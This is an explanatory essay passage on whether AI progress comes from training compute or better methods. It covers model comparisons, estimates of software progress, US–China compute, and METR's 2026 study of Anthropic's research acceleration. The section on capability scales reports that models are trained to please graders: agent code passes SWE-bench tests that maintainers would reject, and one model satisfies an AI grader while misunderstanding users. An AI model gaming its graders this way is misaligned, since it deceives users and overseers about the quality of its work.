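Other experiments give mixed support. A study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, but one on machine translation found little difference between designs as the amount of data grew. The measured gains are good evidence that the advantage grew within the range tested. The evidence for the estimate of several thousand is much weaker. Testing it properly would mean training a large LSTM, which would be expensive and produce a model that nobody would want to use.

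## Comparisons across models, companies and countries

Researchers run scaling experiments mostly on small models, because training a frontier model several times to measure the effect of budget is too expensive. They can include the largest systems by comparing existing models, which come from companies and countries with very different amounts of compute. But those amounts weren't assigned at random. A company with better methods can raise more money and buy more chips, so a model's compute partly reflects other reasons for its quality.

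### What separates 809 models

The largest comparison comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. After correcting the scores for guessing, they fitted this equation:

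ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is zero at a score of 50% and keeps rising as scores approach 100%, where percentages bunch together. The period term is the same for all models released within the same nine to twelve months, so it captures improvements that spread across the industry. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others with the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

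Ten times the compute takes a typical model from 20% to about 35%, or from 50% to 69%. The other terms also translate into compute. The period term was 0.69 higher at the end of the study than at the beginning, so

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5,

and a model from late 2024 did as well as one from early 2023 with 7.5 times the compute.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, the developer 14% and the period about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Compute's share rises to 45% among the 122 models from large developers.

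Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compare the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarize as 80% to 90%. Shares of a single score depend on where one starts counting compute, so the change between the two models is more informative:

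| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Better methods at OpenAI than at Meta | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

By this calculation, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 made poor use of it.

The result depends on two models, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, which dates from September 2026. If GPT-4.5 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still most of the improvement. About half of the model's apparent inefficiency also disappears.

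Compute also seems to matter less among large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. At that rate, compute explains about 70% of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 if the study's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is right, and about half if the lower estimate is. So compute was probably the largest single cause of frontier progress in those years, but its share could be anywhere from half to all.

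### Efficiency away from the frontier

Developers differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. The study estimates that Microsoft's models perform as well as small developers' models that used 60 times as much compute. For the Chinese company DeepSeek, the figure is 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to show any advantage over small developers. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to get the same score.

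Small models have improved especially fast. The least compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

However, some of that efficiency comes from compute used to train other models. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. Training the original on eight trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times the compute used to train Flan-UL2. Microsoft's small Phi models similarly learned from text that larger models had written. The study counts only the compute used to train the small model itself, so it attributes the larger model's contribution to Microsoft's or Nvidia's secret sauce.

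The method has other limitations. Most of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models, and a version normally gets the same compute figure as its base. Any difference between versions of the same base therefore counts as unexplained, which makes compute look less important across the whole sample. The data also omit the experiments behind each model. The main results exclude ten reasoning models because the amount of compute they used to answer the questions is unknown. When they are included, frontier progress appears to depend somewhat less on training compute, though compute is still the largest factor.

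### Twelve points on a science test

Epoch AI made a simpler comparison using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four answer choices each. Models trained with less than about 10²⁴ FLOP mostly did no better than guessing. Above that level, scores were about 12 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in training compute.

This is an average over models from 2023 and 2024, and individual models could be far from it. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about 10²⁴ FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with roughly 20 times as much. Epoch AI lists the same compute for Llama 3 70B, which scored 38%, and Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 45%. Newer models also tended to be larger, so some of the 12 points probably came from better methods.

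The trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute would have been a poor guide to later progress. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2024 OpenAI reported about 78% for its reasoning model o1. On that trend, reaching 78% would take well over 100 times as much training compute as Llama used, which is more than any known run has used even now. OpenAI reached that score with a new training method and extra compute for each answer, without a much larger training run.

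### How researchers estimate software progress

Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI made the best-known early estimate of software progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They used 231 models and measured how well each predicted text. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss but let both parameters and text become more effective every year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β.

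Here t is the date in years, and a and b are the yearly rates at which developers learn to get more out of each parameter and each token. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to reproduce this study's 22,000-fold total by retraining old designs.

Text prediction says little about reasoning or coding, so Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate in 2025 with the benchmark method behind the ECI. In the three model families where only compute varied, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The researchers then subtracted this effect from frontier models. What remained rose by 0.297 units a year, so the saving in compute was

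e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year.

The estimated saving is very sensitive to the 0.168, because that number is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family on its own gives a fourfold saving, and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold saving. Nobody knows why Llama 3.1 is so different. Across all the families, the saving ranges from none to 50-fold.

The same figures imply that software caused a little over half of the progress at the frontier, since capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total. Mertens and colleagues found a much smaller role for software. The results differ partly because Ho and colleagues included reasoning models, which improved mostly through new training methods.

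The Mertens study doesn't give a yearly rate, but one can be calculated from its results. A 7.5-fold saving over roughly 20 months is about 3.5-fold a year, though all of it came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. The same calculation for the largest models gives about 11-fold a year. The rate depends so much on which models are included that this method can't establish much.

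Other studies, such as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, find the least compute anyone has used to reach a given level of capability and measure how fast that minimum falls. This shows how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first because a follower can train on the leader's output. The method can also give badly wrong estimates when there are few data points. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly, that saving would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, a year.

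### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out a more basic problem with the 2024 estimate, which treats every lab as having equally good software on any given date. Some labs have better methods than others, and labs decide how much text to train on after finding out how good their methods are.

A lab with excellent methods might beat its rivals with a modest dataset and so not bother with a larger one. A comparison across models would then include a good model trained on a small dataset, and more text would appear to make little difference. Improvements that came from more text would be mistaken for software progress.

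There is some evidence that this happened. The exponent β measures how much adding text helps. Controlled experiments put it at about 0.37, but the 2024 estimate was about 0.04. Since the calculation divides by β, a value nine times too small makes the yearly rate nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, a threefold yearly saving would shrink to 13%.

Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its dataset. The bias could also go the other way if the labs with the best methods have the most text. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which kind of lab used more data.

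The developer terms in the Mertens study deal with part of this problem by removing any lasting difference between companies. They don't help when a company discovers a promising recipe and then gives more compute to the model that uses it. Whitfill prefers experiments, or cases where a lab's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods.

### The present range

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of software progress differ by an order of magnitude. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated this progress, using the falling price of running models after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

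| Estimate | What it uses | Compute saved each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | Text prediction by 231 models | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | 3-fold |
| Amodei | Informal guess | 4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks, three Llama families | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least compute at each capability level | 60-fold |
| Anson Ho's best guess | Judgment, all stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

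The interval for the 2024 paper comes from a later recalculation with more data. The estimates are not fully independent, because several use Epoch AI's figures for training compute and two of the papers share an author. *The Price of Progress* also measures the cost of running models, which can fall without any saving in training.

In a February 2026 essay on software progress for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts that Whitfill's objection could be devastating for his own 2024 paper. His best guess is still that savings in training compute are several-fold a year, partly because of direct comparisons such as the one between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, which implies a saving of two- to fivefold a year.

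Training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, it accounts for 70% of the growth in effective compute at the low end of his range and 29% at the high end.

### Compute and rank by company

Comparing budgets with models should be easier for companies than for countries. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute each of the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025, for research and serving customers combined. The last column shows their best models' scores on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, as reported by The Decoder.

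| Company | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 50 (GPT-5.2) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 48 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 49 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Below the top three |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Below the top three |

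The three companies with the most compute also had the three best models. With only five companies, this would happen by chance one time in ten. The order within the top three tells us little because the scores are close. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro was one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

We shouldn't expect company rankings to follow compute very closely. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as xAI. If capability rises with compute as it did in the Llama families, that difference equals about four months of progress at the usual pace. A good idea, or a release date a few months earlier, could easily outweigh it. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

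Spending is an even rougher guide than chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, but by the end of the year Anthropic had an estimated 68% as much compute as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added much of that compute late in the year, or paid less per chip.

Anthropic has since moved up. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the index from Artificial Analysis (2026), with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing faster than OpenAI's, so its rise is roughly what we would expect if compute drives progress, but we would also expect it if Anthropic had better methods.

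xAI is the hardest case for the idea that compute determines rank. It carried out the largest known training run, for Grok 4, and its parent company SpaceX owns the largest single AI data centre. Yet on 10 November 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said that Grok 4.8, which was then unreleased, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK reported. Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

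By then xAI had rented a large part of its compute to Anthropic. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about half the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025, and the price is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for that year. xAI was building new capacity at the same time, so it may have had chips to spare. But the deal suggests that good models attracted compute in this case. The chips were apparently worth more to Anthropic than to xAI, presumably because Anthropic had better models and more customers waiting to use them.

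### China's compute and the lag of its models

Comparing countries gives a much wider range of compute, but the figures are worse. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch AI's estimates for individual labs don't yet cover any Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't see how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

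Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. China's share must be below 30%, and is probably far below, since the rest includes other American companies, Europe and the Gulf states. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and others, 2025) attributes 75% of the computing power in a sample of 500 large systems to the United States and 15% to China. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, so they may have access to more compute than China contains.

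Chinese-made chips add little computing capacity so far. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is less than a twentieth of what OpenAI was using a year earlier. It needs roughly twice as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's data centres.

Huawei's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, almost three times as much as Huawei now and a projected nine times as much in 2028. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so Huawei is projected to catch up much faster in memory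 than in computing power.

Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than one might expect from these figures. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that they had been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI (2026) also noted that DeepSeek's R1 came close to American models released only months earlier.

A seven-month lag is about what a moderate shortage of compute would produce. Based on the Llama figures, a model trained with equally good software but about a seventh of the compute would be seven months behind. Taking the three families separately gives estimates from a fifth to a fifteenth of the compute. The supercomputer sample shows a fivefold gap between the two countries, near the low end of this range. The match could easily be luck, since a country's total compute is a poor measure of what its best lab can put into one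 model. If the best Chinese labs have much less than a seventh of the compute of the best American ones, they must be making up the difference with better methods or by learning from American models.

The gap could widen later because China's six leading AI companies have far less AI revenue to spend on chips. They earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

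### Export controls as a partial experiment

In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The ban is close to the kind of change in compute that Whitfill recommends studying. If compute drives progress, Chinese models should have fallen further behind.

US export controls on chips didn't clearly slow Chinese AI companies in the first few years. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. But the early controls were weak. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800, which did arithmetic as fast as Nvidia's best chip but communicated more slowly with other chips, until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. They kept using those chips for years afterwards. The models of 2024 and early 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what a real shortage would do.

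Later models should be more informative, though the controls have kept changing. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a stronger chip, to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for strict controls and calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million would be more chips than any of the five American labs was using at the end of 2025.

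Even a fully enforced ban would be a flawed experiment. Chinese developers can read American papers and train on the output of American models, so they can still benefit from progress made with American compute when chips are scarce in China. The shortage may also push them to look harder for efficient methods, and it has encouraged the Chinese government to support domestic chipmakers. A comparison of lags before and after 2022 would combine all these effects and would rest on a single country.

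Chinese-made chips could also weaken the controls. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. It also expects them to use Chinese chips, at a higher cost, when they can't get Western ones. If so, the controls do more to raise the cost of training a model than to prevent it from being trained.

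### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek became the best-known example used to argue against large budgets in January 2025, when many people concluded that it had matched American labs for less than $6 million. The figure comes from its report on V3, the model on which R1 is based. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

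This figure covers the final run, which consisted of pretraining, then a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, then further training. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million at a rough price of $30,000 each. DeepSeek reported in a 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 cost another $294,000, but that covers only the training on top of V3.

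At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for about 10% to 23% of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek was similar, its research compute for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but that money paid for many models and projects, so comparing it with DeepSeek's $5.6 million would be just as wrong.

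A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours, which would cost about $62 million at the same $2 an hour. V3 did as well or better on most benchmarks with an eleventh of the chip-hours and a similar fraction of the operations. Even if software progress cut the computation needed tenfold each year, five months of it would explain only a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of about four must come from differences between the two companies' methods. For example, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

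The Mertens study gives the opposite ranking, with Meta about twice as efficient as DeepSeek. It assigns each company a single efficiency for the whole period, so DeepSeek's weak early models count as much as V3. Its developer figures are therefore a poor guide to which company is ahead now. DeepSeek published V3's design in detail, so American companies with far more chips could use the same methods.

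## Measurements of how fast capabilities improve

In Ho and colleagues' equation, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount of capability. If compute grows by a steady percentage each year and software also improves steadily, capability should rise in a straight line. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but capability began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's models seem to have been improving even faster since late 2025.

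### The faster pace since 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Growth in training compute can't account for the difference. Even if compute had caused all the progress at the slower rate, it would have had to grow

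5^(14/6) ≈ 43-fold a year

to produce 14 points. Nothing in the companies' budgets suggests growth like that. If compute still adds at most 6 points a year, at least 8 of the 14 come from something else.

This treats the two rates as before and after, which is only roughly right, because some of the models without reasoning came out after September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, compared time periods instead. It found that growth in the top ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in the time horizon by 40% that October. The April date is five months before o1-preview, so either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning had already begun to speed up progress.

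The year before the change was also unusually slow. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023, and almost a year later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.6. Any comparison that starts in that slow period will make the later pace look more impressive.

METR used to estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. After METR revised its task set in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Growth since then is hard to measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

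The two scales roughly agree. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 6 points a year means one every ten months. The inputs did not speed up in the same way:

| Measure | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 6 points a year (models without reasoning) | 14 points a year (frontier since September 2024) |
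| Time horizon | about 3-fold a year | about 10-fold a year |
| Training compute | 5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| AI chips sold each quarter | 6-fold a year (2023) | 2.5-fold a year (since 2024) |

The least certain part of this comparison is the training compute of the newest models, which companies mostly keep secret. Training compute could have grown faster recently than the long-run trend of fivefold growth suggests.

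### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predict the scores of models they weren't fitted to, because people can easily see a bend in a chart with a few dozen points even when there isn't one. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the models released up to a certain date, used each curve to predict the scores of models from the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

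Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when the researchers selected the data in other ways, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

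Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, though. The data are good evidence that progress sped up, but they aren't enough to determine whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. The pair of lines and the hyperbola give similar values for 2025 but very different ones for 2030.

The fourth measure was WeirdML, a test in which a model has only five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models intensively.

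If AI had started improving at everything twice as fast, WeirdML scores should have shown it. But the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is difficult to detect. In follow-up work, METR found that time horizons also grow exponentially outside software, from very different starting levels. That is some evidence of broad progress, but a steady exponential trend in another field doesn't show that progress there sped up in 2024.

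### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outsiders can't usually rule out a hidden jump in compute, but METR could because its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to extracts from METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, they had access to the benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute in different areas, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

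The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index itself is misleading.

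Part of the result comes from models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, caused the acceleration. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. With public models alone, as thezvi concedes, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

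METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it had the internal figures to check. This is the most important finding for anyone who forecasts from compute. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, METR had also thought a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast.

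The most likely cause of the current acceleration is AI itself. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that AI assistance explains around 80% of the acceleration, but considers the number very uncertain. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the increase, which is 40% of current progress and not 80%, as people sometimes think. In that case, Anthropic would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without the assistance.

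Anthropic's employees gave far larger numbers in informal Slack polls. Those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. For example, if half of a project is coding and only the coding becomes 12 times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with many others.

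Anthropic had come close to the same conclusion on its own. In a public document in August, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup was more than twofold. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

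METR also looked for shortages that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months. It found no serious shortage in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

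That argument is reasonable, so the missing evidence is largely about causes. The 1.9 figure comes with a method and a confidence interval, but for the 80% figure readers mostly have to trust METR, whose staff disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

METR is fairly independent, but not completely. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic also invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a finding of rapid progress might have appealed to investors. But according to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so they are less likely to have gone looking for it.

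The study covers only Anthropic, and METR mentions that the company's earlier growth may have been unusually low, so some of the speedup could be recovery from a slow start. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check, though its index is not identical to the study's. From February 2024 to September 2025, Anthropic's best model went from 126.6 points to 146.4, or about 12.5 points a year, while the frontier as a whole went from 126.6 to 150, or nearly 15 a year. If Anthropic now improves 1.9 times as fast as it did then, it gains about 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the frontier's earlier pace. A low baseline therefore probably explains only part of the result.

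### The trouble with capability scales

Claims that progress is accelerating depend more on the choice of scale than claims about which model is best do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models soon master each new benchmark and researchers replace it with a harder one, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The ECI and the time horizon were both attempts to join results from different benchmarks into one long trend, but doing so requires choosing units.

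The choice of scale affects whether growth in the time horizon appears to accelerate. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it rises by more hours each month, while its logarithm rises at a constant rate. Both descriptions are correct, and neither establishes whether AI is "really" accelerating. The ECI also depends on a choice of scale, though less visibly. Its spacing comes from the assumption that scores follow a particular S-shaped curve as capability rises. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others without changing the order of the models.

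Lewis is therefore right in principle that AI has no scale with equal steps, but I doubt that this explains away the change in 2024. The ECI's two slopes would form one straight line only if a point gained above o1-preview's level counted for less than half as much as a point gained below it, and nobody has offered an independent reason to count points that way. Fithian's finding that tenfold gains in the time horizon get harder as tasks get longer suggests that later gains should count for more, in which case the acceleration is larger than the chart shows.

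A more serious worry is that companies train their models to do well on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. METR examined code changes that recent AI agents wrote for real software projects and that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

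This doesn't automatically make the measured pace wrong, because the trend would be unaffected if benchmarks had always overstated usefulness by the same factor. A false acceleration would appear only if the gap between scores and usefulness grew. Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for the gap to have grown since 2024, because it trains models to produce whatever the grader rewards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, complains that the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, but often misunderstands what the user wanted.

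Model rankings can also differ between tests, so which company got more for its money depends on the test used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, according to thezvi. But on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Those two scores are not fully comparable, because Astra's covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

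Revenue is a useful check because customers pay for work and have no reason to care about an index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it is Todd's favourite measure. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026. Sales also depend on prices, marketing and how many chips a company has to serve its customers, so this growth can't confirm that progress doubled, but it does make it hard to believe that the improvement exists only on tests.

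### Competing explanations for the acceleration

The change in 2024 and the one at Anthropic since late 2025 probably have different main causes. Reinforcement learning fits the 2024 change well. It became much more important around then, and progress sped up on tasks whose answers are easy to check but apparently not on WeirdML. It also took little compute at first, so overall growth in training compute need not have changed.

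The same reasoning implies that the boost is temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. As of early November 2026, Epoch AI still described the ECI frontier as rising in a straight line at 14 points a year. Either reinforcement learning can sustain the faster pace for longer than the essay predicted, or something else is now sustaining it.

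Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and Epoch AI can't separate the effect of this from that of reinforcement learning because companies adopted both within a few months. Longer answers are a good explanation for the jump in capabilities when reasoning models appeared, but a weaker one for the faster improvement that followed, since answers would have to keep getting longer every year. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, so at least some recent gains came without more spending per task.

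The effect of better data is harder to judge, because nobody publishes figures on company spending on data over time. If companies bought far more reinforcement learning tasks from 2024 onwards, the purchases would have raised scores in programming and mathematics first.

AI assistance can't explain much of the change in 2024, because agents weren't yet good enough to help much. Even GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of only a little over two hours. METR likewise thinks that other causes played a large part when Anthropic's progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

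In May 2026, before METR's study, Todd doubted that AI assistance was behind the jump early that year. He thought Anthropic had more likely built a much larger model, which brought forward improvements that would have come later anyway. His evidence was that Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor. But progress should slow after a one-off increase in size, and the internal models that finished training between July and October raised the estimated acceleration. METR's figures on training compute also count against his explanation, although they aren't public.

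Measurement error surely contributes something, given the slow year before 2024, Anthropic's low baseline and the focus on tasks that a computer can grade. It could also understate improvement. METR notes that Anthropic's index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Even if METR is right about both compute and AI assistance, funding may still matter. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which doesn't include the chips that run AI agents for Anthropic's researchers. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's spending on training, research and its staff's own use of Claude grew about fivefold in a year. If a rapidly growing share of that money went to agents, spending may have helped cause the acceleration.

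## Economic models and forecasts built on inputs

Trends show how fast AI has improved, but an investor or government that wants to know what would happen if compute grew more slowly needs a model of how inputs turn into capability. In the simplest model, progress is proportional to the growth of compute. In others, AI systems do part of the research, and the results depend heavily on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

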